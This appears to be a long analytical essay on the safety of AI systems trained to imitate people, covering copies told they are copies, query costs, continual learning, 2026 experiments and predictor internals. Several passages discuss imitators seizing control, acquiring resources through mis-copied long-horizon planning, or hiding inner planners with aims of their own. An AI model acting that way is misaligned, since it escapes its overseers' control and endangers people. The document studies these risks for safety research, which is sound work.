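Dai asked whether the imitations would remember their childhoods. Cohen said that good enough imitations would, but the memories would be false because no imitation had lived through them. Dai then asked what would happen if nobody in the training data ever talked about being a child. Presumably the imitation would make something up, he said, but he asked what computation would do that and why training a predictor would produce it. Cohen didn't know what the computation would be, but said that if predicting people's keystrokes required plausible memories, models without them would lose out to models that had them.

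That covers only memories that affect something in the record. If Bob grew up by the sea and it never influenced a letter, nobody could tell from the letters whether he grew up there or on a farm.

Dai also found a flaw in Cohen's original scheme. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the person and picks one at random, according to their weights, whenever it acts. In one model the person might be having good weather and in another bad weather, so somebody who asked about the weather twice could get different answers. Cohen admitted that he hadn't noticed this and proposed that the imitator keep using one model until the real person next stepped in.

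Suppose half the weight is on models in which Bob grew up by the sea and half on models in which he grew up on a farm. If the imitator picks a new model for every reply, two replies about his childhood disagree half the time. Under Cohen's repair, they agree until Bob answers a query. If that query is about a spreadsheet, his answer doesn't change the sea and farm weights, so the next pick is again equally likely to be either. The imitator can look up what it said before, but Bob has never had to continue a conversation in which he got his own childhood wrong, so the data don't determine what it should do about the contradiction. Cohen thought such cases would become rarer and felt they should be avoidable, but he didn't have a method for avoiding them.

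An emulation of Bob starts with his actual memories if the scan captured them, so a thousand emulations of him would all remember the same house by the sea.

Dai also wondered whether an imitation that realised its memories were invented might panic or go crazy, either because a human might do so in those circumstances or because the training data don't cover them. The engineers could study Bob to find out whether he would panic, but even if he wouldn't, the imitation still might because of the gap in the data.

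### A message to copy 7

Cohen said that what an imitation would think it was depends on what it observes. As long as its observations looked like those in the house, anything conscious inside it would think it was a real person. If people would start to suspect that they were software after seeing some strange things, an accurate imitation that saw the same things would suspect it too.

One of the jobs Cohen gives the imitations, managing other imitations, breaks that condition. Dai pointed out that an imitation that knows it has this job will probably guess that it is an imitation itself. That situation is far from the training data. Cohen therefore seemed to assume that somebody had largely solved out-of-distribution behaviour, and that the people in the house would stay calm and safe in the same position.

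Suppose the engineers write to the imitation of Bob: "You are copy 7. Copies 1 to 6 have taken the first six chapters. Please check the seventh." Five years of Bob's letters contain no message like this. By itself, this is the usual problem with unfamiliar inputs, and the usual remedy is to ask Bob.

The engineers send Bob the message. He can see his own hands and the car park outside the window, so he takes it as a joke and types "Very funny. Who is this?" His answer is honest but doesn't help them, because the message is false when he reads it but true when the imitator reads it. Another demonstrator wouldn't help either, because any living person the engineers could use has the same good evidence of not being a copy.

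Asking Bob again makes the problem worse. Suppose the imitator starts with two equally weighted policies. The first gives a probability of 0.05 that the reader accepts the message, which matches how Bob acts at his desk. The second gives 0.9, which we can suppose is how Bob would act if he really were copy 7. The second policy's weight falls to about 0.095 after Bob's first refusal and about 0.011 after his second. That is below the cautious imitator's threshold of 0.05 from the earlier example, so the imitator drops the policy that was correct for copies and stops asking.

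Another difficulty, which more data of any sort would not remove, is that "what Bob would type if told he is copy 7" has at least four readings, so it doesn't specify a single thing to imitate.

| Who is replying | What he has to go on | A likely reply | Can anyone record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at his desk | His hands, the window, the walk to work | "Very funny. Who is this?" | Yes |
| Bob at his desk, playing along | The same, and a request to pretend | "Fine, send me the chapter" | Yes |
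| An author writing a story about a copy of Bob | Other stories about copies | A speech about having no hands | Yes |
| Bob actually running as copy 7 | Whatever signals the software gives him | Unknown | Not without an emulation |

Writing Bob's policy as π_B(a | h) hides the problem, because what he types depends on more than the recorded history h. It also depends on evidence that never enters the record, such as the sight of his hands. Call that evidence e. Then

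π_B(a | h) = Σ_e P(e | h) · π_B(a | h, e).

Every e in the data comes from a man with a body. With unlimited data and a class of policies that includes Bob's, the imitator converges on the first row of the table. It therefore tells everyone that it is a man at a desk, which is exactly the right answer by the standard of its training.

Cohen's replies to Dai adopt this first reading. He said that to judge whether an imitation would do something dangerous, one should ask what the real people do when the system calls them in, such as whether they wonder if they are real or try to take over the world. This makes the target definite and observable. But it also means that copy 7 doesn't believe it is copy 7, which is awkward if its job is to divide a book with six other copies. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues that bounds the chance of unlikely events doesn't straightforwardly carry over either,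 because it assumes that the world doesn't react to whether Bob or the imitator chose an action. A colleague who writes to the imitator as copy 7 is reacting to that difference.

Cohen's scheme for learning from several households has a related limit. Each observation is preceded by its household's number, and an operator who wants a reply in the style of household 2 puts a 2 before the question. The number specifies whom to imitate but not what situation that person is in.

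*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests using a model to predict people instead of training it purely to imitate them. The model could then predict what people would write under a stated condition, including people unlike anyone in its training data. For Bob, the condition might be that he really is running as software, so the model would be predicting the case in the last row of the table. Stating the condition makes the request clearer but doesn't give the engineers anything to check the prediction against.

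A model trained on much of what people have written may well follow the third row, because messages telling somebody that he is a copy appear mostly in fiction. Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this worry, in which an imitator treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story to its usual end. They think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up on purpose. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and an author who doesn't know how to take over the world can only describe a character doing it. This seems right as long as the imitator writes no better than the authors it learned from. The argument is less reassuring about smaller harms, such as deleting files, which a human author would know how to do.

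An emulation of Bob runs his brain on whatever input it receives, so if the engineers send it the same message, nobody has to decide which Bob they meant. The evidence e still matters, but now the engineers supply it. If they give the emulation a simulated desk, a pair of hands and a view of the car park, it has the same reasons to disbelieve them that Bob would. If they give it only text, it will notice that it has no hands. A person might or might not cope with that, but the reply would still be the one in the last row, and the engineers could even use it to train an imitator.

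### Ten seconds of Bob's time

Speed causes trouble even when the message is ordinary. Suppose the imitator runs at 1,000 times human speed and Bob takes ten seconds to answer a query. For the imitator, that wait lasts 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A person who had to wait that long for an answer to each small question would get little done in a day.

Say that each action would take Bob ten seconds and takes the imitator a hundredth of a second. If it queries Bob on a fraction q of its actions, its overall speed relative to Bob is

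10 / (10q + 0.01(1 − q)).

If the imitator queries Bob on 4% of its actions, roughly the rate in the travel agent simulation, it is only about 24 times as fast as he is. At one query per thousand actions, it is 500 times as fast, which is half its speed without queries. To stay above 900 times Bob's speed, it can query him at most about once in 9,000 actions.

With a thousand such imitators, the demand on Bob's time becomes a bigger problem than the wait for each answer. At one query per thousand actions, they would together send about 50 queries a second, and it would take 500 Bobs to answer them at ten seconds each. A single Bob could answer each copy only once every 10,000 seconds, in which time the copy would take about a million actions and experience 116 days. Copies can share what they learn from his answers, which helps if they are all stuck on the same thing. But they may well be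 stuck on different things, since the point of having a thousand copies is to give them different work.

Ten seconds is also optimistic, because Bob has to find out what is going on before he can answer. In one hour of office time, a single imitator does 1,000 hours of work, or 25 forty-hour weeks. If Bob can read a record of the work ten times as fast as a person could do it, he needs 100 hours to catch up on that one hour.

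Cohen's original plan avoids the wait by freezing the model before anyone uses it. A frozen imitator runs at full speed, but it has to extrapolate from new inputs, such as the message to copy 7. An imitator that can query a person gets help, but has to wait for the person to answer. Cohen alternated between the two versions, and in the discussion with Dai he mostly kept to the one with queries.

### Work that nobody has read

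Since Bob can't catch up, he will answer after reading only part of the record. Cohen imagined him reviewing perhaps the last hundred actions. At ten seconds each, that is 17 minutes of the imitator's time, or one second of Bob's.

Dai noticed that this changes what the imitator learns. Suppose the imitator is writing a long program. At step 40 it tried a shortcut that failed, and it left no note. At step 600 it queries Bob, who reads back only to step 500, thinks of the same shortcut and tries it. Suppose also that one candidate policy uses the whole record and gives Bob's choice a probability of 0.1, while another behaves as though it had read only the last hundred steps and gives it 0.6. If the two policies start with equal weight, Bob's answer raises the second policy's weight to about 0.86, and another answer like it raises the weight to 0.97.

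The imitator has access to the whole record but learns to act as if it didn't, because the person it learns from didn't read it. Dai said that in the limit of perfect imitation, the system becomes a human trying to write a good program with amnesia between steps, who can look over earlier actions and leave himself notes. Cohen agreed, and added that one step might be a large chunk of the program and that the imitation could comment and document its work as it went. He withdrew another of his examples, in which an imitation learns new skills from a textbook.

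Bob's memory is a further complication, because he remembers the times he stepped in and may act on those memories the next time. If he steps in to choose one action in a thousand, the imitator might put the chance that he remembers the previous action at one in a thousand. Cohen and Dai considered giving it a record of which actions Bob had chosen, so that it could work out what he was likely to remember. This would improve its predictions of Bob, but between his interventions it would then act like someone who had missed nearly everything that had happened.

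Notes help shift workers a great deal, and much useful work can be split into pieces that a newcomer can pick up. But when the work depends on judgement built up over months, this way of teaching will produce a worker who always performs like someone in their first week.

An emulation that learns as Bob does would remember all 1,000 hours of its own work, and it would not need the real Bob to tell it what he would do next. Bob couldn't supervise it any better than he could supervise the imitator, since he would have the same 1,000 hours of work to read.

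### How copies of ordinary people outdo any one of them

Careful engineers might avoid these strange conditions by keeping their imitators slow and few, but they would lose most of the power that imitators offer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) takes the older view that even a perfect imitator does only as well as its source, and that where imitation has beaten people, it has typically done so by carrying out human actions faster and more consistently. The paper concludes that imitation is unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, though it might supply research assistants who could help with the rest of AI safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* likewise says there is no reason to expect a purely imitative model to surpass the people it learned from.

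Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* against taking comfort from this limit. Developers train the model on nearly everything people have written, so it can plan with broader knowledge than any individual has. For example, a model that imitates a chemist, a patent lawyer and someone who reads Korean fairly well can do a job alone that would otherwise need all three.

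The model can also use tools, including ones it programs for itself and runs on many machines. Some of them can search through far more possibilities than people can, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves in Go. Running many copies of even an unimproved Bob has a similar effect. Suppose he has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem in a day, and an imitation of him has the same chance. If a thousand copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. This assumes that somebody can recognise a correct solution and that the attempts are independent, but copies of one man will tend to get stuck in the same place.

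A thousand imitators running at a thousand times human speed do a million hours of work in an hour. In a day, they do about 12,000 years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year. Bengio and colleagues expect millions of collaborating instances to exchange information far faster than people can by talking or writing, and to avoid the coordination problems that people have because they differ from one another. They suggest that self-replication alone may be enough to take an imitation-trained system past human ability.

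Both views can be right. Each action the imitator takes is no better than one that some person might have taken, but a very large number of such actions can accomplish more than any one person could, just as many people together can build an airliner. But an imitator that surpasses people by being numerous, fast and widely read does so in conditions where it has no human example to follow. Engineers who keep it within the conditions covered by the recorded human behavior have better grounds for trusting it, but they get something more like an ordinary employee.

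### Well-adjusted people in strange conditions

Cohen thought Dai's questions about panic and ambition were worth considering, but minor compared with the usual fears about AI, in which catastrophe is the default. If the training data came from well-adjusted humans, he said, "I don't think everyone ends up dead," however strange things became for the imitations. An imitation might get Bob's values slightly wrong, he argued, but a model of Bob that cared nothing for human life would be an enormous error, and easy to correct from his letters. He also thought that even imitations in charge would pursue their aims lazily and with common sense, as people do.

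Cohen and Hutter later developed this argument further. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

Both versions depend on the imitation staying accurate in these strange conditions. Cohen trusted good prediction, except in the case of learned planners that might arise inside the model with aims of their own. That trust is reasonable for small departures from the record, since it would take a bizarre error for one extra signature on a plan to make an imitation of a kind researcher start killing people. But no recorded person has been in copy 7's situation, so there is no human behavior for the imitation to match. An observer could tell Bob apart from an imitator that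 had seized control, but only after it had done so, and training can't correct an error in a situation that never came up in it.

The argument also depends on how people would behave if they could take total control. In a 2024 forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but thought the reasoning weak. He wrote that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, and that we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly could. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, replied that extra resources soon stop being worth the risk to most people, so someone with ten million dollars would rather invest it than gamble on getting ten trillion. He added that people tend to acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Barnett answered that people acquire power gradually more because of what they are able to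 do than because of what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted the ten trillion, given a way to get it without everyone else's consent. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want human extinction, which is a reason to choose the demonstrators carefully and a serious problem for models that learn from everybody.

Barnett thought imitation was safe because he doubted it would give an AI godlike powers. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, dispute this. They warn that superhuman capabilities could be a serious danger even in an agent with only ordinary human moral flaws and an ordinary wish to stay alive. If they are right about copying, safety depends heavily on what decent people do with sudden power, and there is little evidence about that. Grilo's point about gradual growth is also weaker for imitators, because engineers can start a thousand copies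 in an afternoon even if none of the copies sought more power.

Dai also asked how it could be safe for imitations to have even somewhat inhuman values if seven billion of them could together take over the world. Cohen thought that their operators could control them. He called the arrangement "a dictator's dream" because the operators would decide what each imitation saw, could watch everything it did, and could reward it at almost no cost. He thought history had shown that keeping a vast number of human-level workers in order was a solvable problem. Dai doubted that anyone had found a very robust solution, and he worried that having to maintain that sort of power might corrupt the values of the real people at the top.

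## Whether an imitator can learn over months as a person does

Suppose the operators do keep their imitations of Bob in order and set one to work for six months on a subject that is new to him. Bob himself would know more by the end and would judge plans differently. An accurate imitator has to change as he would, and the more it learns, the less its situation resembles anything in Bob's letters, even if nobody ever tells it that it is a copy. If it can't change in that way, it will still know and judge only what Bob could on his first day, even after the million subjective years that Harris imagined for an overclocked Bob.

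In principle, Bob's policy π_B(a | h) already includes learning over months, because the history h can be six months long and what Bob does at the end of it depends on what he learned along the way. An imitator that matched π_B on long histories would therefore learn as he does. In a 2026 forum post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no practical imitator can match a person on such histories. In effect he denies realizability, because he thinks no policy that today's networks can represent learns for months as a person does.

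### Fixed weights and a changing brain

Byrnes uses a demanding definition of continual learning. Two of his model cases are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Both permanently change themselves as they run, can go from almost no skill to expertise, and can work out things nobody showed them. Keeping track of more facts doesn't qualify. Byrnes says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old stand in for the expert she could become after twenty years in a field.

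His argument depends on how a language model computes. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers (the parameters θ of the earlier sections) that no longer change in ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. The context window is the stretch of text the model can take in at once, including what it has written so far. To produce each new token, the model runs the text through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Anything the model picks up after training has to stay in the context window and the activations.

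When a person studies for a month, the connections in their brain change strength many times, and later changes build on earlier ones. A transformer with frozen weights that imitated this learning would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes through its activations. Byrnes accepts that activations can mimic a few steps of weight change, but he doesn't believe they can mimic millions. He thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but he doubts that it can imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data.

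In another forum discussion, Byrnes turned this into a claim about chess. In his hypothetical, engineers train AlphaZero only to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster strength. They train a transformer on snapshots of AlphaZero taken throughout its improvement, freeze the transformer's weights, and have it try to continue the improvement to 3500. A player rated 2500 would score about 0.3% of the possible points against one rated 3500. Byrnes felt very strongly that the transformer could not reach 3500. The researcher he was debating thought that future imitation methods could, if the imitator also had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would have.

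Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learn how to learn by imitating records of another program's reinforcement learning. Byrnes finds the papers he has read unconvincing because they don't show the transformer discovering strategies that the original program never used. He suggested ending the training records before the original program has finished improving, to see whether the transformer improves past that point. A commenter who had offered one such paper as a counterexample conceded that they had misread its main graph. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate an algorithm for finding the best-paying of several slot machines. They reported that the network, trained on runs of 50 steps, kept learning up to step 100, but the task is tiny.

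Byrnes grants that an ideal learner that considered every computable program would succeed, because the true learning algorithm would be among its candidates. But no real machine could run such a learner.

### Textbooks for a model that has never met a matrix

To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. He then imagines putting linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail, although nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

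His reason is that the ideas of linear algebra depend on one another. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A reader can't understand that definition without knowing what it is for a matrix to act on a vector, which in turn depends on earlier ideas. Understanding the subject therefore takes serial depth, meaning steps that must happen one after another. A forward pass has only as many such steps as the network has layers, because a layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier words, but not what higher layers computed.

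Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs ten of them to form each new idea from the previous one. It can then build a chain of at most six ideas in one forward pass, however long the textbook is. A student has the same trouble on her first evening with the book, but her brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she can start from the sixth idea without rebuilding the first five. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back in time to herself before the course, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them.

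### Whether the model can write itself a better textbook

One commenter replied that the limit holds only within a single forward pass. Each token the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer, so a 60-layer model that writes a thousand tokens performs up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. This removes the strict limit, but a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits back to the bottom layer, whereas the top layer may hold thousands of numbers.

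The commenter thought a capable model could manage with that if it wrote the right words. Suppose the 60-layer model has just worked out the sixth idea and writes a paragraph explaining it. If the first ten layers can recover the idea from the paragraph, fifty layers remain for building ideas seven to eleven. The model also stores its activations for earlier words and can use them when processing later ones. The activations stored at the paragraph's last full stop might hold the new idea in a ready-to-use form, which would serve much the same purpose as an updated weight.

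Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are just more textbook material. In each forward pass, the model processes the books and the notes "with fresh eyes", and the books presumably contain good explanations already. He claims that no text, however long, could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. He thinks even the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the matrix would not help.

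The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but thought reinforcement learning could teach the skill. It could reward a model for writing analogies that suit its own early layers, for producing several explanations so that it can choose among them in later passes, and for noticing when it has failed to understand something. This might be messy and inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, since there are still plenty of easy improvements to find using existing concepts.

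In the toy example, the dispute is about whether a model with ten layers can understand a paragraph about the sixth idea. Human teachers have not written a book that lets a beginner start at the chapter on eigenvectors. But they were writing for people, and an optimizer might find explanations that suit a transformer and would never occur to a teacher. Byrnes's case is therefore stronger against a model trained only to predict human text than against one trained by reinforcement learning to write explanations for itself. That training is a problem for the safety argument, because the model's behaviour no longer comes from imitation alone.

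Byrnes's view can also be hard to test. Another commenter noted that models now do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which seem to require some learning during the task. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but a critic can explain away almost any success this way unless someone has established beforehand what the model had not seen.

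### What an outside training loop copies

Engineers could write a program that collects data while the system runs and updates its weights, for example every night. The system would then learn in something like the full sense. Whether it still imitated Bob would depend on what the updates trained it to do.

If the model were updated on Bob's latest actions, it would still be an imitator, but Bob would have to study the new subject first. At a thousand times human speed, the imitator would get through six months of work in about four and a half hours, but Bob would need the full six months to produce the data.

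If the updates rewarded results, they would pull the system away from Bob wherever his behavior didn't get the best score. Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pac-Man by imitating players who are kind to the ghosts. If reinforcement learning on the game's score then takes over, he expects the kindness to disappear quickly. The argument that an imitator is about as safe as its demonstrator would apply to the program at first, but at some point it would stop applying. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the updates would be working as designed.

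The engineers could also train the system to behave without its notes as it already does with them. This trains the imitator on its own behaviour, so a good imitation should stay fairly accurate after one round. But small errors may add up over a hundred rounds with no new data from Bob.

The researcher who debated the chess claim with Byrnes suggested a more ambitious method, in which engineers would write down a large family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that learns as a given person does. The system would then change its own weights by that person's rule, and it would still be an imitation after years of change. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, given such a family, but he objected that in practice trying out a learning algorithm means running it, which takes a lot of computation. Even ambitious searches of this kind cover a space of about 100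 bits, which is far smaller than the code of a real learning algorithm. Bob's letters would also provide little evidence for such a search, because he may have taken up only two or three new subjects in five years.

### Models without the modern world, and models without zero

Several experiments from 2026 resemble the linear algebra test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text predates digital computers, so they could test whether such models can learn to program from examples. They showed a series of models trained on old text a few randomly chosen Python functions, then asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. They compared each model with one of the same design trained on the web.

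The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, and it may, but changing one character is much simpler than building on a new field.

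Flaws in the training text complicate the comparison. The software used to scan old books makes many mistakes, and in controlled tests Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some later information also leaked in, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can answer a question about an event after its cut-off date, some later text has probably got into its training data. A test of new concepts needs this kind of check, because even a few leaked pages of linear algebra would undermine the result.

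Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, withheld something much smaller, the number zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 4+9−8+8=13, in which the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10 or 20. Some of the models, with 124 million parameters, had first learned English from text stripped of arithmetic. The researchers then tested the models on problems such as 3−3 and 2+6+0. None learned to handle zero, and two open models with about a billion parameters also failed.

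The models did better when Zeng and colleagues mixed problems involving zero into the training data. With 64 such problems, the model that had learned English got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model without English needed roughly twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. So weight updates quickly taught a concept that the models had failed to work out for themselves, which fits Byrnes's view. But the models saw each example about 160 times, far more often than a child would need to. They were also small, had no chance to reason in writing before answering, and were given no explanation of zero to read. The missing explanation matters most here, because Byrnes's claim is about a model that can read the textbook.

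*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,899 tasks that depend on 500 accompanying documents. Experts wrote both, and the documents contain knowledge that the models were unlikely to have met, such as the legal system of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1%. On tasks that required finding laws in experimental data or working within a simulated environment, the average was 11.8%.

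These scores date from February 2026, so newer models may well do better. The marking is also strict. *From Context to Skills* (2026), which uses tasks of this kind, counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. The benchmark's tasks have 16.6 criteria on average, so a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from ignoring what the document said, which is a different problem from a lack of serial depth. Most readers could also follow the laws of an invented country without first learning many new concepts that build on one another. The benchmark shows that models in early 2026 often learned poorly from what they read, but it doesn't establish Byrnes's explanation.

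*From Context to Skills* also puts the note-taking reply into practice. A model studies an unfamiliar document, writes a short file of skills, and reads that file before each task, with no change to its weights. Byrnes's objection to notes would apply to this file too.

### Writing a document into the weights

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a newer technique as evidence that language models are catching up. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network that reads a document and outputs a change to a language model's weights, in the form of a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + αBA, where α is a scaling factor and B and A are thin matrices. If W has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns, it holds about 21 million numbers, while B and A together would hold about 92,000 in the adapters they mostly used.

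They trained the second network so that the altered model, without the document, gives the answers the original model gives with the document in its context window. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the altered model reached 82.5% of the original's score. Each update took less than a second, compared with 40 seconds or more for methods that train the model separately on each document. On three sets of longer documents, it reached roughly 86%, 53% and 48% of the original's score.

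The adapters can also damage the model's existing knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues fed in the irrelevant sentence "You are a useful assistant", the adapted model scored 0.096 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 0.201 for the original model with the same sentence in its context window. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as one about the document, and they think adding unrelated questions to its training could help.

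*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a model with 284 billion parameters. On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the altered model's top guess for the next token was right 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than the original model's guess without the document. This accuracy measures how well the model can reproduce a text, which a student can do without understanding it.

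Six months of work would produce so many documents that keeping a separate adapter for each would be impractical. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines several adapters into one of fixed size, and reports that merging the second network's intermediate results works better than merging finished adapters. The fixed size still limits how much a system can take in, and the expertise a person would gain in a new field might not fit.

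Byrnes didn't think Doc-to-LoRA was continual learning in his sense. The training method supports him, because Charakorn and colleagues trained the system to match the answers the same model gives with the document in its context window. If a model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context window, this training would teach it to give the same confused answers without the book. But the technique might help if a model stored each chapter in its weights before reading the next. Its early layers could then use the ideas of chapter one when it read chapter two, much as a student can draw on them after a week's study. The published tests measure how well the model answers questions about a text, so they don't show whether this would work.

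The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more hopeful than Byrnes about combining notes, retrieval and weight updates. It reports that large pretrained models forget much less during new training than small ones do, although the problem remains. It considers cumulative learning, where each subject makes the next easier, current models' weakest point. It adds that a model might reach new insights in mathematics even if it learns a new domain less efficiently than a mathematician. For an imitator, some forgetting would do more harm than the loss of skill alone. If nightly updates gradually wore away Bob's habit of never making rash promises, the system might get better at its work but lose the trait Bob was chosen for.

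### An emulation with no lasting memory

An emulation can have the same fault if its makers copy the brain's electrical activity but leave out plasticity, the process by which experience changes the connections between neurons. In the earlier notation, their version of F would update the firing of Bob's neurons but keep the connections as they were on the day of the scan. The software Bob would remember his childhood and could hold a conversation. He could keep a thought in mind while the activity carrying it continued, but he would form no lasting memories. Even if he read the first chapter of the linear algebra textbook every day for a subjective year, he would not be ready for the second.

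If the engineers compared him with the real Bob over a few minutes of ordinary talk, the two might seem very similar, just as a frozen imitator can match Bob's letters. Longer tests would expose the problem, but adding a single slow learning rule afterwards might not fix it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that the connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, so some of the missing changes would affect even how he followed a sentence.

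## What a system that predicts people well might compute inside

Engineers who emulate Bob know roughly what their software computes, because they copied it from his brain. Training an imitator adjusts its parameters until its predictions are good, without anyone choosing what it computes. Whatever process produces those predictions will also produce the answer to the message to copy 7. If that process resembles Bob's own thinking, the imitator may handle the message much as he would. If it predicts him some other way, Bob's good character gives us much less reason to trust the imitator.

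### Why predicting Bob can be harder than being him

In a 2023 forum post, Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to think of language models such as GPT-4 as imitators rather than predictors. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes, as in "10403, 101, 103". Whoever wrote that line chose the primes and multiplied them. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to factor 10403 to get 101. If it can't factor and guesses evenly among the 143 three-digit primes, its log loss on the first prime is about 7.2 bits. If it can factor, its loss is at most about 1 bit, for not knowing which prime comes first. Training therefore rewards factoring, although the writer never factored anything. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

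The same gap exists between Bob and a predictor of Bob. Let z stand for what he is privately thinking, x for what he has written so far, and a for his next word. Then

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | x, z).

Bob writes from a single thought, which amounts to drawing one sample. To assign the right probability to his next word, the predictor has to weigh every thought that fits his words so far. Yudkowsky, borrowing from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, describes text as a shadow of the processes that cause it. Bob may spend an afternoon on a paragraph that a model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. He also makes slips without trying, but the predictor has to know him well to expect them. An actress could play Bob's slips perfectly without being as careless as he is, and in the same way, having to match Bob's output doesn't limit how capable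 the predictor can be.

Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if systems trained to predict people ended up thinking as people do. Several commenters thought this went too far. One argued that we can learn little about a system that is nowhere near a perfect score from how hard that score is to reach. If a program playing rock-paper-scissors sees its opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet the program can win a third of its games without doing so. Another commenter thought that a predictor with limited computing power would use it where it helps most. It would ignore a person's random slips, and it would often predict their systematic mistakes by reproducing the reasoning that leads to them, because that would take the least computation. This would make the predictor more like the person.

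The order of information in the training data also matters. A model that predicts moves in human chess games learns to play like a human, and would lose badly to a dedicated chess program. But if each record names the winner before the moves, an operator could write that White wins and then have the model predict White's moves. One commenter argued that a good enough predictor would then play better than the people it learned from.

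In principle, one can check how much a model relies on human reasoning by comparing two ways of forecasting how a news story will turn out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while thinking the story through. If the written-out reasoning gives a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. The commenter who suggested this comparison expected mixed results, because models also pick up knowledge that people can't put into words, and thought a strong enough predictor would eventually have almost no use for the human steps.

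A model that imitates Bob could contain planning for either of two reasons, and the difference matters for safety. The model might be reproducing Bob's own planning, in which case the aims are Bob's. Or it might be planning how to predict Bob, in which case it has an aim of its own and produces his replies only as a means to that aim.

### A Bob who never stops looking ahead

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a slightly wrong copy of Bob's planning could itself be dangerous. Bob's decisions come from planning, so a flexible model that prefers simple explanations should learn something close to his way of planning, but probably won't learn it exactly. In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or values outcomes only up to some limit, and the imitator learns the planning without the limit.

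Suppose Bob looks twelve months ahead. He chooses the plan with the largest value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂,

where r_k is the benefit he expects in month k, less the cost. A plan that costs 10 units now and pays 1 unit a month from the thirteenth month onwards is a pure loss to him. A planner that looked twenty years ahead would count 228 payments and see a net gain of 218. Getting hold of money or computers often has this shape, with an early cost and a benefit that lasts for many years, whatever the planner wants them for. A program with no limit at all is also slightly shorter than one that states a limit of twelve, so a learner that prefers short programs would lean towards it if the record didn't settle the matter.

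Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He wrote that mistakes in copying a person might be fairly harmless, and that engineers could restrict the model so that it can't learn anything like planning. But a model restricted this way couldn't do the parts of Bob's job that need planning.

### Why a killer would be a bad imitation

No human has ever taken over the world and let humanity die out, so a system that did so would be imitating people very badly. Cohen and Hutter think this puts the burden of proof on those who predict that imitators would cause a catastrophe. They see a much larger danger in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitators.

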